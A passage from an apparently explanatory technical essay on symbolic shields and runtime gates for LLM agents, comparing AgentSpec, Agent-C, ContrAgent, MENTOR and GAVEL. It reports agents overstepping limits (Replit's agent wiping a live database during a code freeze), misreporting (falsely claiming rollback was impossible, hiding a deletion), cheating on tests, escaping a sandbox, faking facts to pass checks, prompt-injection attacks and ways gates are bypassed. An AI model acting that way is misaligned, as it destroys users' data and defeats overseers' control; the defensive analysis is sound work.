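Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. Because errors in such a model accumulate over time, the shield looked only ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games on a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts on a larger maze, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%. With four, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded. A shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can miss a trap that closes later, while one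 based on the winning region has no such limit.

The more basic problem is that val(a) assumes the best possible behaviour after a. An agent that keeps choosing slightly risky actions can accumulate a large total risk, even though the shield approves each one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such shields do not bound the total. In its simulation of a battery-powered device, one agent had a 47.9% chance of failure without a shield. A variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield blocked practically none of the agent's actions and left that chance unchanged, although the limit was 1%.

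Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two accounts. In each account it can take a harmless action or one that is certain to do harm, and the limit on the total probability of harm is 50%. An agent that would do harm only in the first account is within the limit, as is one that would do harm only in the second. To avoid interfering with either agent, the shield has to allow the harmful action in both accounts. But then a third agent could do harm whichever account it reached, with a total probability of 100%. The shield cannot tell these agents apart in time because it observes only what the agent does after the actual toss, not what it would have done after the other result.

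A shield can stay within the limit if it fixes in advance which of the two harmful actions to allow. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, from the choices an agent proposes. In a simulated corridor with a pit, where the risk limit was 20%, one agent's own choices carried a 12.5% risk. A shield that permitted only the safest actions allowed 2% of this agent's choices, while the new shield allowed 94%. For the battery-powered device with its 1% limit, the safest-actions shield allowed 77% and the new shield 79%.

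An ordinary shield can compute a winning region from a list of possible results, but these guarantees bound total risk, which also requires the right probability for each result. A program can estimate those probabilities for ghosts in a game by counting their moves, because the ghosts follow fixed habits. Few companies could estimate how likely a colleague is to empty the backup folder tomorrow, so for most agents with tools, a shield's risk percentage would mainly be a guess.

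### When the shield cannot observe the whole state

Suppose the backup store doesn't announce which copies it has marked. The gate then can't distinguish B from C. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, handle this with belief supports. A belief support is the set of all states that are consistent with the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation z, the new set is

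B′ = {s′ : s′ can follow some s ∈ B under a, and z can occur in s′}.

The shield must find an action that is safe in every state in the set. The set is {B} after the deletion and {B, C} after a day's wait. Restoring the film is then safe in both states, but waiting again could lose it. So the shield lets the film stay off the disk for one day, whereas with announcements it could stay off until the store marked the copy.

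The induction proof works as before, with sets of states in place of single states. It needs a complete list of possible next states and observations, but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues warn that an agent may violate the rule if the model's transitions differ from the real ones.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation, because even six states have 63 non-empty subsets. Carr and colleagues reduce it by splitting the model into overlapping parts, computing a shield for each, and allowing only the actions that all of these shields allow. This took 77 minutes for a simulated chase with 49,235 states, while computing one shield for the whole model ran out of time. A developer might split an agent's tools similarly, for example into files and payments, as long as the model includes every way one part can affect the other.

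Belief supports are much less useful when observations come from an error-prone classifier. If any label can occur in any state, however rarely, no label rules out a state, so the set of possible states stays large. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found that a shield based on belief supports can then be too cautious to be usable. They studied agents that use a neural network to recognise their situation, such as an aircraft that follows a runway's centre line by camera. From labelled examples, they estimated how often the network gives each answer in each true state, and put a confidence interval around each rate. Their shield allows an action only if, for all rates within the intervals, the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability.

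The guarantee requires that the environment's dynamics be known exactly and that the true error rates lie within the intervals. The method ensures the second condition with high probability for data like the examples. Each rate applies to a single state, so the rates remain valid if the agent visits some states more often than before. They may no longer be valid if the inputs themselves change, for example because of fog. The same approach could suit a gate that relies on a language model to label text, but a new style of customer email could likewise make the measured error rates invalid. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models tested, and the faster version has no such guarantee.

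*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports another drawback. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft, a shield based on uncertain perception improved safety, but the aircraft sometimes reached states in which the shield allowed no action. An agent that edits files can usually stop and ask for help at that point, but an aircraft moving along a runway can't, and neither can an agent in state C with a day left to save the film.

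### Where the model comes from

All of these methods require a model of the environment, and language model agents usually don't come with one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach, though they argue that it's unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the state. Ray, writing about agents with tools, adds that shields assume a finite abstraction and predicates that a program can check, but that tool calls contain unbounded data, such as amounts and names, and that some rules depend on what a text means.

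This objection seems right for an agent with an unrestricted shell. A list of every result that can't be ruled out for one command would include nearly every state of the computer, so the winning region would be almost empty. A shorter list would make the shield more useful, but nobody could show that it was complete.

The objection is weaker for an agent with a narrow set of tools. The action model already describes what each tool does, so the modeller only has to add the tool's other possible results and the changes that other people and programs can make. The modeller can also leave out everything that doesn't affect the rule. Jansen and colleagues' largest safety model of Pac-Man had about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game, because it left out which dots the player had already eaten. A modeller can also merge all amounts over a spending cap, as in Ray's analysis of counters.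 Anand and colleagues' system, MENTOR, turns its translated rules into a finite game, so the approach is already in use for language model agents.

Even a single tool can have a result that its documentation barely mentions. Suppose an airline's `refund` tool returns "paid" or "rejected", and the rule is that no customer may receive the same refund twice. If the connection fails, the agent receives neither answer, although the bank may have paid. A modeller who treats a timeout as a rejection leaves out the state in which the bank has paid but the agent has no confirmation. The shield will then allow a second attempt, and the customer may be paid twice. If the model includes that state, the shield treats both "paid" and "not paid" as possible after a timeout and blocks another refund until a query to the bank shows which is true.

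## Making every action pass through the gate

Even a shield with a perfect model can't block a call that never reaches it. The principle of complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), requires a system to check every access to every object. Security engineers call a program that does this a reference monitor. They also require it to be small enough to verify and protected from alteration by anything it controls.

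For `delete(f)`, complete mediation means that the agent can remove a file only through a call that the gate has checked. The gate's proof assumes this, often implicitly. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption explicit. It treats the language model as an attacker that knows every rule and can split a forbidden plan into innocent-looking steps. It assumes that this attacker can act only through the monitor and can't change the rules or the program that checks them. The monitor stopped every attack in two test scenarios, but the assumption is hard to meet in practice. Wu and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an open-source agent system that gives the model full read and write access to the operating system.

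### Ten tools and a shell

An agent that tidies a disk could have ten tools, such as `list_folder`, `read_file`, `back_up` and `delete`, each of which runs a short piece of fixed code. A developer can read the code for all ten and confirm that only `delete` removes files. Another agent could do the same job with a single tool, `shell(command)`, which runs whatever command the model writes.

A gate has to translate each concrete call into a symbolic action before it can look up any preconditions. For the first agent, the tool's name settles this. For the second, all of these commands can destroy `thesis.doc`:

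```
rm thesis.doc
mv empty.txt thesis.doc
find . -name "*.doc" -delete
python tidy.py
```

The gate must classify each of these commands as `delete(thesis.doc)`, and the third also as a deletion of every other matching file. The last command doesn't name the file, and its effect depends on the contents of `tidy.py`, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. No algorithm can determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. If the gate misses one such command, it doesn't test `backed_up(thesis.doc)`, and the guarantee for `delete(f)` no longer protects the file.

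The cautious alternative is to give `shell` the worst effect it could have, which is to remove every file that it can write to. Regressing the file rule through that effect gives the safety precondition

for every file f: ¬`writable(f)` ∨ `backed_up(f)`.

This is sound as long as the command can't reach the backups. But while the command can reach `thesis.doc` and that file has no backup, the gate has to block even `ls`, which only lists a folder. If the command can reach both the disk and the backup store, it could erase both copies of a file, so the gate has to block every command.

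Many gates instead classify tool calls by keywords. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested this approach on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. A program sorted calls into classes such as "destructive" or "financial" by words in the tools' names, and five rules required an earlier approval for each risky class. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every call that looked risky. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where harmless runs also move money, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

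The sorting program also made mistakes. Its pattern `ack`, meant to detect acknowledgements, matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and the program counted some read-only tools as approvals. In a live gate, an error like this could allow a deletion that nobody had approved. These errors occurred with named tools, and a shell command gives a keyword rule much less information.

### Closing the other routes

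The simplest remedy is to replace the shell with narrower tools. This is often possible for a domain-specific agent, such as an airline's booking assistant, but a programming agent has to run programs. If it has a `run_tests` tool and can edit the tests, it can run any command by putting it in a test. A narrow tool limits what the agent can do only if the agent can't change the code that the tool runs.

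Operating-system permissions let the agent keep its shell. The developer runs the shell under an account that can write only to a scratch folder, and a separate process with wider rights carries out `delete` after the gate has approved it. On Unix-like systems, the right to remove a file normally depends on the permissions of its folder, while the right to overwrite its contents depends on the file's own permissions, so the developer has to withhold both. The cautious precondition for `shell` then becomes usable, because `writable(f)` is false for everything outside the scratch folder. Permissions make the gate the agent's only way to change files outside that folder, but they can't replace the gate, because ordinary file permissions can't express "only if a backup exists".

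File permissions also don't cover the network. A shell that can reach the internet and read a stored password can delete data in a cloud service without touching a protected file, so the developer has to restrict connections and credentials as well. The software that enforces this confinement can also fail. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Once an agent has escaped, a gate on its official tools doesn't protect anything the agent can reach by other means.

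The third remedy is to put the check at the resource. A file server could reject any request to delete a file that has no backup, whoever makes it. This covers deletions by shell commands, nightly clean-up jobs and people, and the server can check and delete in one step, as in a conditional write. But somebody has to build the check into every resource, and a file server normally has no record of whether the user confirmed a deletion in conversation. An agent with an administrator's password may also be able to switch the check off. For irreplaceable data, it seems worth using both permissions and a check at the resource.

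### A database wiped during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent still wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Lemkin described the incident in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised.

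The gate would have stopped the agent if the deletion had required that no freeze be in force or that Lemkin had approved this particular change. A gate can store the freeze as a single fact, much like the revoked access in Ray's email example. The more obvious precondition, `backed_up(database)`, would probably not have helped. Since the rollback worked, a usable copy must have existed, so the gate would have allowed the deletion. The records would have survived, as they did, but the application would still have lost its live data for a while.

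Whether the call would have passed through the gate depends on where the gate was placed. According to the agent's explanation, in a screenshot that Lemkin posted, the command was `npm run db:push`. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but the command is plausible. `npm run` executes a script defined by name in the project's settings, and `db:push` is a common name for a script that changes a database's structure to match the program's code, which can involve deleting tables.

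A gate on a tool called `drop_database` would have received no call. A gate on the shell would have received the text `npm run db:push`, but nothing in that text suggests deletion, so a list of destructive commands would not have blocked it. The gate could enforce the freeze without recognising deletions by refusing every shell command that has access to the live database, because any of them might change it.

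That would also block harmless commands, such as one that counts the records. Masad announced a better remedy, automatically separating development databases from live ones. The agent's shell then can't reach the live data, and changes to that data can go through one dedicated tool with the freeze as a safety precondition.

### Why the check runs outside the language model

Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, but an instruction only makes a forbidden call less likely. The benefit of a separate check depends on how often models break rules without one, and the available measurements differ widely in what they count.

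*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested agents on 50 planning tasks, 40 of them solvable, such as moving hospital patients between wards. The agents read the rules in English, while a hidden PDDL model checked every action. A run ended if the agent attempted an action with a false precondition. This happened in 66% to 68% of runs on the solvable tasks, depending on the agent's design. The agents could query the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when in doubt, but they queried it before only 7.3% of their actions.

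These rates overstate how often current systems violate preconditions, because the researchers deliberately tested older models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions). The rates also count violations of applicability preconditions, not safety preconditions.

In one version of the agent, a critic (a second call to the same model) reviewed each action before it ran. Violations ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it, while the share of runs that reached the call limit rose from 0.6% to 15.0%. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state, so it could easily make the same mistakes about the state. A gate that can query the state itself doesn't have this problem.

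Nguyen's *VerAct* also compared the two kinds of check, on limits such as maximum medication doses and spending thresholds. Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly through confusion about time and arithmetic errors. When the model proposed actions and a separate symbolic check tested them, the success rate was 80.1% over 28,080 episodes. There were no violations, as would be true with any correct check. Ordinary code can easily keep a running total of doses, so there is little reason to ask a language model to do it.

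Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents built on current models cheat on ordinary tasks. The tests use 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

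In one scenario, similar to the disk example, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A gate with the safety precondition ¬`in_use(f)` would have blocked the deletion if the cache recorded who was using each file.

Even at the best rate, 0.8%, an agent would cheat in about eight of 1,000 similar tasks. Real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the rate can't be applied to them directly. Nobody can derive a rate from collections of real cases either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, but nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

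As models improve, a gate will have fewer errors to catch. When Bui and colleagues tested a gate with household planners, it helped the simplest planner most. Their own planner already made fewer errors, and the gate raised its share of successful steps by 0.016, which was not statistically significant. This is a reason not to expect a gate to raise average performance much, though average performance matters less where one wrong call destroys something irreplaceable.

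### AgentSpec: rules attached to events

A gate outside the model still needs a way to intercept calls. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, connect theirs to the software that runs the agent, such as the toolkit LangChain. A rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. One for a programming agent could read:

```
rule @inspect_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
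enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to run Python code, the gate evaluates `is_destructive_cmd` and asks the user if it is true. Depending on the rule, the gate can instead stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or have a language model re-examine the plan. A rule that uses re-examination guarantees little, because a model again makes the decision.

A household robot has narrow tools, with a separate event for each action, such as `pick`, `pour` or `turn on`. A programming agent has a general tool that runs any code under a single event, `PythonREPL`, so safety depends on whether the condition recognises dangerous code.

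AgentSpec's results fit this difference. It eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories of household tasks and all traffic law violations in the driving scenarios tested. On a benchmark of 25 types of risky code, it prevented unsafe execution in "over 90%" of cases. This makes it a useful filter for code, but a sound gate would have to block every dangerous program.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. For household tasks, 96% of the actions these rules flagged were dangerous, but they flagged only 71% of the dangerous actions. A developer who checked only for false blocks would not have noticed the other 29%.

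### Agent-C: a solver that checks each call

AgentSpec's rules mostly concern the current event. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current state of the tools. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Forall` restricts every call to a tool. For example, a rule can let an online shop's agent look up an order only if an earlier call has identified the user and the order belongs to that user.

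Agent-C translates the rules Ψ and the trace τ of calls so far into first-order logic. For a proposed call c, a solver then tests whether

(τ followed by c) ∧ Ψ

can be true for some continuation of the run. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. If it finds none or gives no answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call, so a slow solver causes false blocks and no false allows. This test is weaker than a shield's. Agent-C needs only one continuation that would satisfy the rules on paper, whereas a shield needs one that the agent can bring about whatever the environment does.

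With open models, Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it. After a violation, it backs up to the tool's name and generates the call again. The providers of closed models don't give outside programs this much control, so with those models Agent-C prompts for a new call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C returns keeps a compliant trace compliant, assuming that no other process changes the tools' state. That assumption failed when a clean-up job removed the backup of `thesis.doc`. They tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-Bench. "Completed" below means that the agent finished the task without breaking the policy.

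| Model and tasks | Conformance without checks | Completed without checks | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |

Conformance with Agent-C was 100% in every case, compared with an average of 82% for the open models under AgentSpec's rules. In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated user tried to make the agent break the policy. Without checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole harmful task in 29% of runs and GPT-5 in 4%, while neither did so in any run with Agent-C. The checks raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

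An agent can conform fully to a rule and still do harm, because the rule can be looser than the policy behind it. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' rule for this policy accepts any payment method whose identifier contains `gift_card`. On its own, the rule would let the agent send a refund to someone else's gift card, and the run would still count as conforming. Another of their example rules forbids calling `rm` with a path equal to `/root`, but it allows `/root/`, with a slash at the end, which names the same folder.

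### ContrAgent: assumptions and guarantees

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, divide each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In their system, ContrAgent, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent refunds only what they permit. Both parts are formulas in a temporal logic for finite runs. The guarantee "no refund before approval" looks like this:

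(¬`Call(refund)` U `Call(approve)`) ∨ G ¬`Call(refund)`.

U means "until" and G means "always", so the formula requires that the agent either makes no refund until it has called `approve` or never makes one. Other predicates compare numbers. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a $50 refund, the gate blocks the call even after approval.

Every predicate is either true or false at each step, so the formulas have no variable for "the same file". To require a backup of the file that the agent is about to delete, a developer has to compare the files inside a predicate. In Agent-C, one rule with a variable covers all files.

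The division between assumptions and guarantees matters when the environment doesn't behave as assumed. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield allowed every action once its model proved wrong. ContrAgent blocks events that permanently break an assumption, as well as those that break a guarantee, and reports which failed. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, although this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

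Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt worked fairly well for safety here, but it led to many refused tasks. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence for checking outside the model, since a company can then change models without weakening the check. However, the share of permitted tasks the agent finished fell to 68% with the weaker model.

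In a replay of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the rules, the contracts caught only 75% of the runs. Xiao and colleagues found almost no errors in how ContrAgent read the calls, and attributed the misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

They also replayed AgentDojo's recorded attacks on 22 models. Here ContrAgent blocked calls that sent something to a recipient who appeared only in a tool's output and wasn't a legitimate target for the task. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. But ContrAgent took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. In some, for instance, the planted text only changed the agent's reply to the user.

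These checks also depend on records that an attacker may be able to influence. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple check of where a payee came from in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee to the specific lookup that returned it fixed this. ContrAgent's counters rely on the surrounding software to report every call. If the agent issues a refund through a shell and the software doesn't record it as a refund, the counter doesn't increase, and the gate will later allow a refund that exceeds the cap.

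## What the agent does after a call is blocked

When the gate blocks `delete(thesis.doc)`, the file is safe, but the disk is still full and the agent still has to finish its task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defends gates that sometimes block valid actions, on the grounds that an agent can recover from a blocked action but not from a failure that raises no error. In its example, the edit "insert after line 12" runs even if the file has changed, and puts the text in the wrong place. An edit that has to match the surrounding text fails, so the agent gets an error and can read the file again.

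Agents don't always recover from a blocked call, though. An agent may repeat it, try other forbidden calls, or give up halfway through the task. Suppose an airline's agent tries to change Ana's flight by cancelling her old reservation and booking a new one. If the gate allows the cancellation but refuses the booking because the payment card isn't in her profile, Ana is left without a flight even though both decisions followed the rules.

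### Agents that get stuck

Dantas and colleagues reported a discouraging τ-Bench result from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), in which agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation in most settings. The study tested two small open models on 165 airline and retail tasks. Before each call, the same model was prompted again to check the proposed call against the policy, and it could send the call back with a critique. After at least one refusal, agents completed 21% of tasks in the best case and almost none in the harder retail tasks. The reviews also raised token use to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the usual amount, which is the "tax" in the title.

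This is weak evidence about symbolic gates. The verifier was a fallible language model, and after it rejected three proposals in one turn, the system ran the last one anyway. An agent could get a forbidden call through by persisting. Many violations came from agents that made up customer IDs to get past the login, and these agents would rarely finish a task safely with or without a gate.

A limit on attempts is sensible, but reaching it should end the run, not switch off the gate. If the gate's check is exact, repeated attempts only waste time, but if a fallible judge decides, each attempt is another chance that a forbidden call will be allowed.

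Wrong refusals are especially hard to recover from, because the agent may have no way to meet the conditions for approval. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard, the language model that judges compliance, blocked 50 calls in a row while an agent tried to book a flight. It blocked even harmless searches for lacking the user's confirmation, though the manual did not require confirmation for them. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it reached its call limit.

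### Stopping, asking and explaining

The agent should stop when the whole task is forbidden. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) therefore uses different messages for a call that needs revising and a task that is harmful throughout. The message for a harmful task tells the agent to call no more tools and to explain its refusal in plain text, since suggesting another call could only help it do harm. The gate still has to block any further calls, because the agent may ignore the message.

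Other calls need only a person's consent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In its example, an attacker's text in a tool result instructs a shop's agent to charge an exchange to the attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and the corrected call passes. The confirmation works once, for that exact call and the current state of the data, so an agent can't use consent to a $20 exchange for a $200 one.

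Asking for permission helps only if someone can grant it. Sankar and colleagues ran a second test on DTap, a benchmark of attacks, in which agents could read data but had no way to get permission to make changes. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion stayed the same in the telecom tasks, where ordinary requests needed no changes, so the loss seems to come mainly from the missing permissions rather than from the checking.

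An agent can also give up on a task by handing it to a person. In retail tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 transferred 23 of 114 tasks to human staff when it had no gate. In one of those tasks, it had already found the customer, the order and the replacement product, and only had to make the exchange.

A simpler response is to explain the refusal. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare "not executed" with a message that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Across five Qwen models on τ²-Bench, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. With explanations, agents later carried out 48 of the blocked actions in a permitted form, compared with 34 with bare refusals. Explanations raised completion for four of the models but lowered it for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each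 task ran only once per condition, with a simulated user, so differences of a few points may be chance. The difference in completion between no gate and a gate with explanations wasn't statistically significant, but agents without a gate made at least 33 forbidden calls.

An agent also learns from an explanation which fact to fake, such as the urgent business need that agents invented in the travel tasks. Explaining a rule is therefore safe only if the gate gets the required fact from a source the agent can't write to.

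### MENTOR: suggesting a permitted call

Anand and colleagues' system, MENTOR, gives the agent a specific call to make instead. Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason when no economy seat is available. In temporal logic, the distance rule for a route (x, y) is

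¬(`booked_train(x,y)` ∨ `booked_flight(x,y)`) W `checked_distance(x,y)`,

where W ("weak until") forbids bookings until the check happens, or for the whole run if it never does. Another formula requires a successful booking before the run ends.

MENTOR converts these formulas into a game on a graph, similar to the games other shields use. Each vertex records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. A program then marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps fulfil an open duty. The agent may make any safe call, but if the call isn't progressing, MENTOR adds a reminder of the agent's open duties to the result.

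Here is how the trip could go:

1. The agent proposes `book_train`. Nobody has checked the distance, so MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests `check_distance(Toronto, Chicago)`.
2. The agent tries `book_flight` instead, and MENTOR blocks it for the same reason.
3. The agent calls `check_distance`, and the answer is 700 km. Flights are now safe, but ending the run with `done` is still unsafe because the booking is outstanding.
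4. The agent proposes a business-class flight. The graph marks `book_flight` as progressing, but the arguments break another rule. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.
5. The agent books economy. The booking succeeds, and `done` becomes a permitted call.

Step 4 needs a separate check because the graph covers only the choice and order of tools. The manual's rule on classes becomes

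class = business → `business_allowed`,

where the history of the run determines `business_allowed`. The user gave no urgent reason, so this is false. MENTOR uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, to find a permitted alternative. Because the message suggests economy, it doesn't prompt the agent to invent an urgent reason.

MENTOR can deliver its advice as text or act on the agent's choice of words. A language model writes a tool call in small pieces called tokens, assigning each possible next token τ a probability p(τ). With an open model, MENTOR can change the probabilities to

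- 0, if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names or would complete an unsafe argument
- p(τ) + ηb, if the token continues a progressing call
- p(τ), otherwise,

and then rescale them to add up to 1. Here η is 0.5, and b starts at 1 and rises with each step on which the agent doesn't make the progressing call. If a progressing call's next token has a probability of 10% and MENTOR masks nothing, the boost raises this to 40%, and to 55% if the agent ignores the call once. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but break a rule together.

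Token masking helped a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, treat a simulated patient who needed food rich in magnesium. The agent had to check the inventory before giving food, but without a shield it always gave the patient milk straight away. When MENTOR blocked this call and returned advice to check the inventory, the agent repeated the call and left the patient untreated. With masking, the agent couldn't write `give_food` first, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave the patient that.

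### How much the advice helped

Anand and colleagues report Pass^5, the probability that all five runs of a task succeed. It is a strict measure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score only 59% if the runs were independent. These are the results for two commercial models, which received the advice as text:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
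|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 percentage points, so Haiku's three-point gain on the retail tasks could easily be due to chance. On the airline tasks, Haiku's success rate in a single run was 67% both with and without the shield.

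The comparison with other gates used open models. For Gemma 4 on the Operations tasks, Pass^5 was 51% without a gate, 62% with AgentSpec, 47% with Progent, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR's text advice. On retail, it was 16% without a gate, 19% to 21% with the other three gates and at least 25% with MENTOR. In 13 of 20 runs of one travel task, AgentSpec blocked business class but didn't suggest economy, and five runs ended without a booking. However, AgentSpec did better than MENTOR with Qwen3.6 on held-out Operations tasks, scoring 77% against 70%, when it used rules from MENTOR's own translation process.

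On a second benchmark, with 51 banking tasks, Llama 3.1's success rate rose from 0% to 76% with text advice and to 43% with masking. Qwen3.6's rate rose from 82% to 90%. The advice therefore seems to help most when an agent doesn't know the procedure.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, because Qwen3 without a shield scores 45% on the Operations tasks in the main results but 28% in a later comparison. The shield may also make a few tasks impossible. With GPT-5.4 mini on Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks the agent completed at least once in five runs fell from 95% to 86%, although the share it completed every time rose. An overly strict rule could produce this pattern, because it would block the same task in every run.

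MENTOR also eventually stops enforcing open duties. In the four sets of tasks in the table, it lets the agent call `done` after 25 calls even if a duty is still open. It doesn't check what an agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues don't recommend it for agents that talk to customers.

### Repairing the call or the plan

A program can sometimes correct the mistake itself. Sankar and colleagues have Lean search a finite list of edits to a blocked call's arguments x for an edit x′ such that

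x′ preserves the user's intent ∧ the policy allows x′.

If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, for example, Lean can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It also proves that the policy permits the new call, but whether a payment of 40 is useful to the user depends on how the developer defines intent. On recorded refusals, Lean found a repair for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of an argument's value, in a median of 2 milliseconds.

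Often the problem is a missing step, which a program can add if it has the whole plan. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. Its symbolic model gives preconditions and effects for nine actions, such as `open` and `grasp`. Before the robot moves, GAVEL checks a language model's plan against the symbolic model step by step. If the plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, GAVEL inserts steps to go to the fridge and open it. It also adds steps to close opened containers and switch off dangerous appliances. These resemble the steps that Weld and Etzioni's planner added to make an action safe. GAVEL returns the plan to the language model only if it can't derive a correction from the symbolic model.

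Wang and colleagues compared ways of handling errors on 100 long tasks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B: tasks completed | Calls to the language model | Qwen3-8B: tasks completed | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the first plan | 22% | 1 | 41% | 1 |
| Return errors to the language model | 55% | 3.4 | 76% | 2.7 |
| Repair from the symbolic model only | 68% | 1 | 76% | 1 |
| Repair, then return the remaining errors | 89% | 1.7 | 92% | 1.5 |

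GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, it raised the completion rate from 25% to 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 39% to 99% with Claude Sonnet 5, with almost no increase in planning time.

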